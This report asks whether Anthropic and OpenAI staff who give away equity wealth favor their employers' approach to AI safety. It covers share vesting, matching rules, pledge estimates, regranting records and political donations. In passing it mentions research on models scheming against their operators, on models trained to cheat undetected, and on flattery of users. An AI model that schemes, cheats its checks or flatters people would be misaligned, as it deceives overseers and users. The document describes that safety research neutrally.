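# Whether donors enriched by Anthropic and OpenAI equity favor their employers' approach to AI safety

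## The donors, their equity and what favoring an employer's agenda means

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Both companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to acquire shares), and both have grown so quickly that early employees now hold fortunes on paper. Many of them intend to give a large part away. Some of that money will go to AI safety, a loose field of researchers, policy analysts and campaigners who want to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm.

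These donors know AI safety from working at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they own equity in these companies, which much of the field wants to restrain. If their gifts favor the kinds of safety work that their employers do and recommend, it might be because of expertise or self-interest, or because people who liked a company's approach went to work there.

People in the field usually call a company that trains the most capable models a *lab*. A *lab donor* is a founder, employee or former employee of a lab who gives from wealth earned as equity in it. Most lab donors still work for the company that made them rich, so "employer" usually means a current employer, though it can also mean a former one.

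### Who holds the stock

Anthropic's co-founders are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so their views on safety were strong enough to quit over before any Anthropic stock existed. Their interest in philanthropy goes back even further. In an Associated Press story that KSL carried, Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

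The staff are a much larger and newer group. Anthropic employed 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 when 2024 ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of them take part in the company's equity donation program.

OpenAI's founders, staff and alumni form the other population. Some early employees received equity worth six figures in 2019, which could fund gifts of millions of dollars at the company's later valuations, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). The two populations overlap. Jan Leike, for example, co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced systems under human control, and now leads alignment science at Anthropic.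 Someone with that history could own stock in both companies, so assigning each donor to one employer will misclassify some of them.

### How a share becomes a grant

Employees receive stock options or restricted stock units, which *vest*, or become theirs to keep, after a set period of work. Only vested shares can go to charity. An option holder must also pay an exercise price to turn an option into a share. At Anthropic that price is small next to the gain. IBTimes UK gives an average exercise price of $2.89, while the shares first sold to the public at $83. On 30 June 2026, the paper gain on all outstanding options was $98.2 billion, including $50.1 billion on options that holders could already exercise.

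Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the company arranges occasional sales. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each. A much bigger tender offer, which is an organized sale at a fixed price, followed in April 2026, when holders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the sellers, along with Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who earlier ran the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Sellers can use the cash for anything, including donations to political groups.

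Donating shares usually makes better tax sense than selling them and donating the cash. When Anthropic employees donate vested shares that they pledged in advance, the company adds shares of its own, called the *equity match*. The rate is 3-to-1 for longer-tenured staff and 1-to-1 for newer ones. Employees whose offer letters are dated 17 May 2024 or later get only the lower rate, according to Protos, which quotes the plan that Anthropic filed with its stock market registration. The matching shares are nonvoting Class N stock.

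The match covers only gifts to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which may lobby within tight limits and may not campaign for candidates. Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) may do more of both, but gifts to them are not matched. An early employee's $1 million of stock therefore becomes $4 million at a research charity and stays $1 million at an advocacy group. This gives donors a financial reason to favor research over lobbying, whatever their opinions of either. The program treats all 501(c)(3) charities alike, whether they collaborate with Anthropic or think it should not exist.

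Many donors will give away their shares before choosing which working charities to support. They can put the stock into a *donor-advised fund*, a charitable account that lets them take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. KSL reports that Anthropic works with vendors of these funds, including a company called Daffy. The law sets no yearly payout requirement for such accounts. Shares put into one are legally a completed gift that the donor cannot take back, but a safety organization receives nothing until the fund makes it a grant.

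Anthropic staff donated shares in a large matched round in August 2026. The company recognized a $2 billion expense for the match, which it settled in October with about 28 million Class N shares. The staff's own gifts therefore totaled between about 9 million shares, if all were matched 3-to-1, and 28 million, if all were matched 1-to-1. They were worth about $0.7 billion to $2 billion at $71.43 a share, the price Protos derived from that expense and share count. These are completed gifts rather than pledges, but they cover every cause the staff care about, not only AI safety.

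Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day. The offering came with a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell or transfer shares for a fixed time. Eligible staff may transfer up to 10% of their covered holdings from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. For most holders, the restrictions end after 180 days, on 17 May 2027, or sooner if the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027 before then. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, based on the prospectus before the final pricing, counted up to 316 million shares eligible on the first day and up to 3 billion at the stage tied to those first-quarter results. The co-founders have the longest lock-up, at up to 365 days, but some of their shares become eligible for release after around 180 days.

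OpenAI staff have been able to donate equity only when the company held a donation round. Storyboard18 lists rounds in 2021, 2022 and November 2025. In the last, which was about 18 months overdue, current and former staff could donate vested equity valued at roughly $483 a unit. They had little time to decide how much to give, and the company advised them to consult tax or financial advisors. The article mentions donation matching only at rivals such as Anthropic. If OpenAI staff have given less than Anthropic staff, the infrequent rounds and lack of matching could explain much of the gap.

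### What staff and founders have pledged

The widely quoted figure for Anthropic employees' pledges, $23 billion, is an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which worked backward from the match. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relayed the estimate. Each matching share at the 3-to-1 rate stands for a third of a pledged share, and each one at the 1-to-1 rate stands for a whole one:

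pledged shares = (3-to-1 matching shares ÷ 3) + 1-to-1 matching shares

If 84% of the 550 million shares are for 3-to-1 matches, those 462 million shares match 154 million pledged ones. The other 88 million match an equal number, so the pledged shares would total 242 million, worth $23 billion at $95 each, the price early in the first day of trading. At that price, the matching shares are worth a little over $52 billion. TechCrunch's figure is $53 billion, and the match being "more than 550 million" shares could explain the difference.

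The estimated value of the pledges depends heavily on the 84% figure. The published dollar totals imply a split very close to it, but that is weaker evidence than a figure in the filing would be. With the same 550 million matching shares, pledges would be worth $17 billion if every match were 3-to-1 and $35 billion if the matching shares were divided evenly between the two rates.

If the split is right, people on the 3-to-1 rate would contribute about 64% of the pledged shares, and those shares plus their match would make up about 78% of the combined total. These people received their offers before 17 May 2024, and Anthropic employed only about 940 people at the end of that year. Most of the money given by Anthropic staff would therefore come from a group that probably numbers under a thousand and joined when the company was small. The typical 2026 employee's views on AI safety will have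 little effect on the totals.

The *founders' pledge* is a separate promise by the seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged equity is worth about $79 billion at the last private price and $112 billion at the IPO price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's registration statement describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that their timing, amounts and recipients remain open. The founders' remaining 20% would still be worth about $30 billion at the closing price of 23 November.

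The table values the Anthropic pools at that closing price, $87.64. The share counts for staff pledges and the match follow from the estimate above.

| Pool | Who picks the recipients | Shares | Value | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges | The employee | about 242 million | about $21 billion | Pledged, mostly under lock-up |
| Equity match | Follows the employee's gift | about 550 million | about $48 billion | Reserved by Anthropic |
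| Founders' pledge | The co-founder | about 1.35 billion | about $118 billion | Revocable promise |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company | 846.8 million | about $74 billion | Contributed to the fund, no payout timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | about 26% of OpenAI | about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation | Held as a stake in OpenAI |

### Money that the companies control

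The last two rows do not belong to lab donors, although press totals often combine them with the rest. TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion, for example, combines the Public Benefit Fund with the staff pledges and the match, but excludes the founders.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah) reports that the fund received 5% of the company's shares and that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund could support nonprofits, pay particular populations directly or address AI's effects on workers. Anthropic has said that it will not use the fund's equity for lobbying or political contributions, but it does spend other money on politics, including $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group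 that advocates for AI safeguards.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional newsletter and a weak source, put the foundation's stake at about 26%, worth roughly $220 billion, which is consistent with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and what it called "AI resilience".

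An institution decides where grants from either pool go, and an employee who disagrees has no say. Counting these grants as lab donors' gifts would measure corporate strategy instead of the donors' own preferences. The equity match is harder to classify because Anthropic pays for it but the employee chooses where it goes. It should count as personal giving when we look at which causes donors support, but be kept separate when we measure their generosity.

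Giving stock away does not end a donor's ties to the company either. Sataua notes that a co-founder can donate up to 98% of the shares held at the IPO and remain a member of the founders' company that controls 50.1% of the ordinary vote. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, ordinary employees receive Class E, a special voting stock, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor. It also describes two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

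### The labs' safety agendas and the alternatives

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, including when it becomes more capable than they are. Both labs approach it mainly as an experimental science. In January 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of directions that they recommended to people outside the company. It includes:

- evaluations of what models can do and of whether they behave as intended;
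- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings;
- AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model so that it cannot do much damage even if it is misaligned;
- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them;
- resistance to jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a similar approach. The company prefers learning from staged model releases to reasoning from theory alone, and it looks for safety methods that improve as models do.

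This is *empirical alignment work*, research that runs experiments on existing large models. *Theoretical alignment work* uses mathematics or conceptual argument and needs no access to large models. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years studying how an idealized reasoning agent should make decisions or think about itself. The Alignment Research Center has looked for formal ways to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

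The two camps disagree mostly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones. Theorists doubt they will, arguing that a method can pass every test on a model too weak to detect the test and then fail on a model that can, so researchers need some understanding of why the method works. Empirical researchers reply that decades of theory produced few methods anyone could apply, and that current models already show early forms of these failures, which researchers can now study directly.

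Much safety work deals with problems other than alignment. Governance researchers outside the labs study laws, audits, liability and international agreements, and their conclusions may or may not conflict with the labs' plans. Campaigners such as PauseAI want governments to halt the development of more powerful systems, which would conflict directly with those plans. Theoretical alignment work doesn't threaten anyone's revenue, but it is less useful for a lab's next model than an interpretability tool or a better training method.

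### A stated position and a commercial interest

Favoring an employer's approach can mean favoring its stated position or its commercial interest. An employer's *stated position* is a policy that the lab publicly supports. Its *commercial interest* is whatever raises the company's value or leaves its plans unconstrained, whether or not the company says so publicly.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The financial interests and the purpose still diverge on particular policies. Anthropic supports "pacing the frontier", a slower and more coordinated advance of the most capable models. thezvi reads the registration statement as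 saying that the company will adopt only one part of this on its own, embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work within a lab), and will do the rest only if the whole industry does. thezvi also reads it as putting "closing the loop", in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, at the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. thezvi thinks that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, which would fit a document written for people buying stock.

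An Anthropic employee who donates to win binding limits on how fast every lab may automate its research is supporting the company's stated position. But if the gift succeeds, it also delays the plan that the employee's remaining shares depend on. A purely self-interested donor would make this gift only if they expected the limits to hurt competitors more, which is possible because a rule with high fixed costs can protect a large company from smaller ones. A gift for interpretability research doesn't conflict with the donor's financial interest. Anthropic recommends this research, it may improve Anthropic's products, and no plausible finding would stop the company from training its next model. A gift to a campaign for an immediate halt goes against both Anthropic's stated position and its commercial interest, which makes it the clearest sign of independence a lab donor can give.

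### Measuring a lean

The *lean* of a donor group toward an agenda is the share of the group's AI safety money that goes to that agenda, minus the share that a comparison group gives to it. In a hypothetical example, if lab donors put 70% of their safety giving into empirical alignment work and other donors put in 55%, the lean is 15 percentage points. A group's leans across all agendas sum to zero, so a positive lean toward one agenda means a negative lean toward at least one other. The 70% alone would be weak evidence that lab donors favor empirical work, because that work needs expensive computing power and engineers and may take most of any donor's safety budget.

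People who fund AI safety from wealth made elsewhere are the natural comparison group but a poor control, because two major funders among them invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, the largest such funder, distributes the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Their spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another major safety funder, led Anthropic's first investment round. If these funders also favor the labs' approach to safety, for whatever reason, comparing employee donors with them will understate how much the employees favor it. Small donors with no stake in any lab would be a better control, but they give little, and often to recipients the large funders have already vetted.

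Dollar totals also give a few people most of the weight, as the estimate for Anthropic's early staff suggests. One co-founder's choice could reverse the whole group's lean. Counting donors would avoid that, but it would measure what lab staff tend to support rather than where the money goes.

Even an accurate measure of how much donors favor their employer's agenda would not show why they favor it. One possible cause is *selection*, meaning that people already held the lab's views before they joined, and the Anthropic co-founders' departure from OpenAI over safety fits this well. Donors may also have learned which research helps by working with frontier models. Or they may have a financial interest in the agenda, or tend to fund people they have met. At Anthropic, the 501(c)(3) rule would by itself reduce giving to political advocacy, even among donors who favored it.

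Planning to give everything away does not remove the financial motive either. Staff pledges and the match total about 790 million shares, so a $10 fall in the share price would reduce the value of the donations by nearly $8 billion. An employee who wants nothing for herself and believes her chosen charities save lives has a respectable reason to dislike policies that would lower the share price.

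Comparing the two labs could help separate some of these explanations. Where Anthropic supports a policy and OpenAI opposes it, financial interest and selection should both lead their staffs to give differently, while shared expertise should lead them to give similarly. The comparison can't separate the explanations for gifts to empirical alignment work, because both labs do this work and recommend it.

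## Records of gifts to AI safety work

Few gifts from lab donors to AI safety organizations are public under the donor's name. One of the more detailed lists is *Funders*, published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do. It covers donations of $70,000 or more, and two of the individuals on it used to work at OpenAI. Girish Sastry gave $100,000 for robotics research in December 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

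It's unclear whether either gift came from OpenAI equity. After OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, which gives him another source of wealth. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025). His gift also went through Manifund, a funding platform where people often direct other donors' money, so the money may not have been his own. On Manifund, he explained that credible benchmarks would help forecast when AI could automate AI research, and that policymakers need those forecasts.

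The two named gifts from former OpenAI staff total $300,000, less than 1% of the roughly $47.8 million that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI since June 2022.

### Why most donors stay anonymous

Much of the anonymity comes from donor-advised funds. The money in each fund legally belongs to its sponsor, which is itself a charity. The sponsor's public yearly tax return lists the organizations it paid but doesn't identify the account holder who recommended each grant. On the recipient's return, the sponsor counts as the contributor, and US charities can withhold contributors' names from the public copy anyway. If two Anthropic employees each gave $5 million through such a fund, one to an interpretability group and the other to a group that wants to shut Anthropic down, an outsider would see two payments from a sponsor and couldn't connect either to Anthropic.

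Gifts made through a private foundation are much easier to trace, because the foundation must publish a return that lists its grants and major contributors. A co-founder who preferred privacy could put the same shares into a donor-advised fund instead.

Tax returns also arrive late, since charities have until May 2027 to file for 2026 and can extend that deadline to November. If Anthropic staff put their shares from the August 2026 matched round into donor-advised funds, the funds' sponsors will report those gifts only as part of their totals.

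A recipient can reveal who gave through a donor-advised fund by publishing its donors' names. Epoch AI identifies three such gifts: $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah and $100,000 from Carl Shulman. But donors who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

Some organizations refuse money from AI companies or their employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told the AI newsletter Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, doesn't accept personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so their absence from its donor list doesn't show what they think of its work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away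 billions. Where will it go?* found no published policy on gifts from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Regrants by lab staff in 2023 and 2024

Manifund's regranting program is the closest substitute for a public record of gifts by lab staff. Donors give money to the program, and *regrantors* each get a budget and choose the recipients. Manifund publishes the regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons for each grant.

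Lab staff who work as regrantors give away other people's money, so their grants show which work they favor but not how generous they are. They still have a financial interest, because an Anthropic employee's shares rise and fall with the company no matter who paid for the grant.

The table lists early grants in which lab employees took part. Where outsiders contributed too, the amount includes their money.

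| Date | Lab regrantor | Recipient | Amount | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 and October 2023 | Leopold Aschenbrenner (OpenAI) | Four projects supervised by Ethan Perez of Anthropic | $400,000 | Empirical |
| August to December 2023 | Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), with one outsider | Apollo Research | $335,000 | Empirical |
| August 2023 | Hubinger, with three outsiders | Timaeus | $143,000 | Empirical and theoretical |
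| September 2023 to August 2024 | Hubinger, with one outsider | ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Journalism and analysis |
| Around the end of 2023 | Hubinger, with one or more outsiders | Lawrence Chan | $30,000 | Planned as empirical, became theoretical |

Aschenbrenner's grants are the clearest case of a lab employee favoring an approach to safety. An older list of regrantors on Manifund shows that he was on OpenAI's superalignment team at the time. Of the four projects, one looked for cases where training on human feedback makes models flatter their users, another tested whether debates between models help people judge answers, a third tried to make models' written reasoning match how they reach an answer, and the fourth built deliberately flawed models that learn to cheat without getting caught. In Manifund's *4 different projects*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was excited to see "more external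 empirical alignment research like this". The $400,000 total is his October grant, which he called his remaining $200,000, plus an earlier $200,000 payment shown on Perez's account page.

Perez worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so Aschenbrenner was backing a kind of research that both labs do and wasn't helping his own employer compete. Some of the money probably went back to OpenAI, since Perez wanted to spend part of it on credits for OpenAI's models. The sum is far too small to matter to OpenAI, but empirical work generally sends some money to the labs, because they sell access to the models it uses.

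Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against the people running them. When the Anthropic employees contributed, it had already raised about $2 million from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It later tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Two payments, of $200,000 and $100,000, make up most of the Apollo total, but Manifund's transaction list omits the senders, so we can't split the total among Hume, Hubinger and the outsider, Marcus Abramovitch.

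Hubinger's other grants are more varied. Before joining Anthropic, he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theory-focused group. One grant went to the Timaeus team, which wanted to use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to explain why structure forms in abrupt steps while a neural network trains. In its Manifund proposal, the team planned to test the theory with experiments on small models. This work differs from the evaluations and training methods that Anthropic relies on day to day, though Anthropic also does interpretability research.

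Chan planned to use his grant for experiments on *adversarial training*, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. He later reported in Manifund's *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment* that Anthropic and other labs had begun investing heavily in this area. He wrote two theoretical papers on interpretability instead, because he thought theory was getting too little attention. The grant would count as support for the labs' approach if sorted by its proposal, but as support for the alternative if sorted by its results.

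About $735,000 of the $946,000 in the table went to clearly empirical projects. This can't show whether the donors favor empirical work, because most of the joint grants come from a list of Manifund's biggest successes, which Manifund published to raise money. The outsiders on the same list also backed empirical work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 for a test of models' knowledge of dangerous weapons. Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, and Abramovitch gave $27,500 to two interpretability projects whose tools Google DeepMind and Anthropic later used.

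The outsiders' choices weren't independent of the lab staff's either. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* reports that Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who led the Timaeus team. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money from their own budgets after Hubinger funded and endorsed the project. Manifund thinks public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund has an interest in telling this as a success story, but the sequence suggests that a lab employee's endorsement can attract much more money than the employee gives.

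Hubinger also has an earlier record as a grantmaker, which could in principle help separate selection from the effects of working at a lab. He was a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021). He was probably still at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then. Similar choices before and after he joined Anthropic would favor selection. But the fund's managers score applications together, so the published grants don't show his individual preferences. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) lists nine later managers of the fund but not their employers.

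### A tally of the 2025 grants

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants from the program's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. They were worth about $2 million. Two of the regrantors worked at AI labs when Manifund compiled its profiles. Perez leads Anthropic's adversarial robustness team, which tries to make models harder to trick, and Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda directed 80% of the money directed by lab staff, and his job gives him no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. The tally is therefore better evidence about how working at a lab affects grants than about how Anthropic or OpenAI equity does.

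The table sorts the grants by their titles and, where available, their descriptions. It leaves out 21 grants worth $87,000 that weren't for AI safety, such as a study of how to reduce people's need for sleep. It also leaves out Richard Ngo's three grants, worth $120,000, because he used to work at OpenAI and fits neither group well. "Governance and strategy" includes advocacy, and "other" includes journalism, films, training programs, online forums and projects with unclear methods.

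| Type of work | Two lab employees | Share | Ten outsiders | Share | Lean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment work | $120,000 | 21% | $436,000 | 36% | −14 |
| Theoretical alignment work | $0 | 0% | $132,000 | 11% | −11 |
| Governance and strategy | $305,000 | 54% | $108,000 | 9% | +46 |
| Other | $135,000 | 24% | $540,000 | 44% | −20 |
| Total | $560,000 | | $1,216,000 | | |

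(The leans come from unrounded figures.)

The lab employees gave a smaller share of their money to empirical alignment work than the outsiders did, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if they favored their employers' approach. This result is due to one recipient, Forethought, which studies how society could get through the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $200,000 from Nanda and $100,000 from Perez. If we exclude Forethought from both groups, the lab employees put 46% of their money into empirical work and the outsiders put in 38%, a lean of +8 points.

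Counting grants instead of dollars also reverses the sign of the lean. Empirical projects received 13 of the lab employees' 24 grants (54%) and 38 of the outsiders' 98 (39%), a lean of +15 points. Nanda made many small grants to interpretability tools, a workshop and student research, and then one very large grant to Forethought. His giving therefore favors empirical work by number of grants and other work by dollars, and both measures describe his preferences accurately.

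The dollar lean also depends on how grants and donors are classified. Joel Becker, who works at METR, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney. The table counts this grant as empirical because of Becker's related grant for measuring models' hacking abilities. If it belongs under "other", the lean shrinks from −14 points to −2. Ngo's classification makes less difference. He gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers, and $20,000 to an alignment residency and a seminar. The lean is −18 points if he is counted as lab staff and −11 if he is counted as an outsider.

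Neither lab employee clearly funded theoretical work, although the title of one $11,000 grant from Nanda leaves its method unclear. This is weak evidence that they prefer the labs' approach, because six of the ten outsiders gave nothing to theory either. If we picked two outsiders at random, there would be a one-in-three chance that neither had funded any. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla, colleagues at the AI Futures Project, supplied $110,000 of the outsiders' $132,000. Most of that went to research on how AI systems should reason about other agents that they can't communicate with.

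Gifts to advocacy for binding limits on AI would be a better test of independence, but there are almost none to compare. Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, gave $10,000 to a persuasion campaign for an AI treaty between the US and China. He also gave $5,000 to Evitable, which Transformer lists with PauseAI among the organizations unlikely to get much Anthropic money. These two gifts make up about 1.2% of the outsiders' total. At the same rate, the lab employees would have given about $7,000 to such advocacy, so the fact that they gave nothing is only weak evidence about their independence.

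Perez is the only current Anthropic employee in the tally, and his grants don't seem to favor his employer's research agenda. He wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. In March 2026 he gave $10,000 to Transluce, which builds tools for probing models' behavior and internals. His page also shows two grants made after the tally ends. He gave $26,685 to a project on how AI models treat animals, and $13,315 to an effort to get more companies outside the US and EU to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to keep people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. About a quarter of his $150,000 went to empirical work. None of the four projects threatens Anthropic's business, so we can't tell from his grants whether he would fund one that did.

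The regrantors often gave to the same project at the same time. Five regrantors funded Forethought in February 2026, and Perez, Nanda, Kidd and Mangla each gave Transluce $10,000 that March. When lab staff and outsiders act on each other's recommendations, their giving becomes more alike, which reduces any measured lean toward the employers' approach among lab staff.

Manifund also chose the regrantors for their knowledge of AI safety. Many of the largest holders of Anthropic stock are engineers and executives with other specialties, and they may give differently once the lock-up ends. Manifund now wants lab employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets, because many of them can finally sell shares. It tried this with a small-grants program run by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* argues that lab employees have context and expertise that outsiders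 generally lack. If many of them accept, their grants will create a record of named lab donors choosing safety projects with their own money, which donor-advised funds don't provide.

### Tallinn, an investor who never worked at a lab

Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic but has never worked there. His giving should resemble that of Anthropic staff if owning equity shapes which safety work people fund, and differ if the job matters more.

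Much of Tallinn's money goes out through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks panels of recommenders to assess applicants, so its grants reflect their judgment as well as his. His support for Epoch AI, Apollo and Neuronpedia looks much like the lab employees' giving. The fund gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October, in addition to the $600,000 that Tallinn gave Epoch from his donor-advised fund in January 2025. The fund also supported Apollo before the Anthropic employees did, and it funded Neuronpedia, one of the interpretability projects that Chen and Abramovitch backed.

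The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems because these recipients come from Epoch AI's donor list and Manifund's accounts of its own successes, so lab staff or their fellow regrantors were already likely to fund them. A fair comparison would require sorting all of the fund's grants by type and calculating Tallinn's lean the same way as the regrantors'. Even then, a close match could result from a shared financial interest or from everyone in a small field taking advice from the same people.

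Tallinn has also acted against Anthropic's commercial interest. He signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asking labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. So someone with a large stake in Anthropic can still support a pause. But Tallinn was already rich from Skype and had worried publicly about AI for years before Anthropic existed. An employee who reports to a manager at Anthropic and has most of her wealth in its shares would have more to lose by supporting one.

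### Gifts to farmed animals

The largest reported sum from people in the AI industry to any single cause went to farmed animals. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animal welfare, estimated that donors tied to the industry gave the cause about $40 million in the first seven months of 2026. Fore (2026), in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*, attributes much of the momentum to Bollard's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2025.

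The figure deserves some caution because it is one person's estimate, and Bollard's job is to attract money to this cause. "Donors tied to the AI industry" could include investors and staff at companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. The podcast's share is also much smaller than the headline implies. Patel's fundraising campaign brought in $2.3 million, and repeat donors later added $200,000. The dinners about factory farming that Patel and Bollard organized at AI companies, including OpenAI, may have led to other gifts, but Fore doesn't give a total for those.

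Even half of Bollard's estimate would be about four times the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors have given to all projects since 2023. The donors have already made these gifts, apparently with their own money. No lab recommends farm animal welfare as part of its safety agenda, and improving it doesn't raise the value of AI stock. At least some of these donors are plainly pursuing priorities that didn't come from their employer's research plan.

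That independence may not extend to AI safety. A donor could give half her fortune to animal charities and the other half to safety research that her employer recommends. Farm animal charities make no demands of Anthropic or OpenAI, so she can support them without annoying a manager or lowering the value of her shares. If she funded a campaign to halt AI development, she might do either.

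## Records of political giving

Political gifts are a better test of lab donors' independence than gifts to animal charities, because candidates take sides on laws the labs care about. US campaign rules also require federal candidates to disclose their donors' names and employers.

### What US filings show

Federal candidates and *political action committees* (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The reports list individuals whose gifts total more than $200. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, a person may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the 2026 primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A *super PAC* must also name its donors, but it may accept gifts of any size and spend without limit on advertising as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

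Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) don't have to name their donors. They can give money to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the group as the donor. One such group, Public First Action, had sent super PACs at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors by spring 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Between April and June it sent nearly $10 million more to one of those super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Some of that money could have come from lab employees, so the public totals for donations by lab staff are minimums.

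The filings also contain errors. One person appeared as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of gifts despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. They also omit gifts to candidates for state office, because states keep their own databases.

A political gift costs the donor more than a charitable one. It isn't tax-deductible, a donor who sells shares to make it owes tax on the gain, and Anthropic's equity match doesn't cover it. People who make these gifts anyway probably care about the policies, the candidates or both.

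### Anthropic employees

In March 2026, Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to four candidates for the House of Representatives who favor AI safety laws. By mid-October their total had risen to $674,562, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Later filings will add gifts from the last weeks of the campaign, but many of the donors had already reached the legal limit.

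| Candidate | From Anthropic staff | Record on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | $263,000 | Wrote the state's RAISE Act | Lost the June primary |
| Scott Wiener, California | $202,199 | Wrote the state's SB 53 | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | $191,863 | An architect of the state's AI law | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | $17,500 | Co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission | Won |

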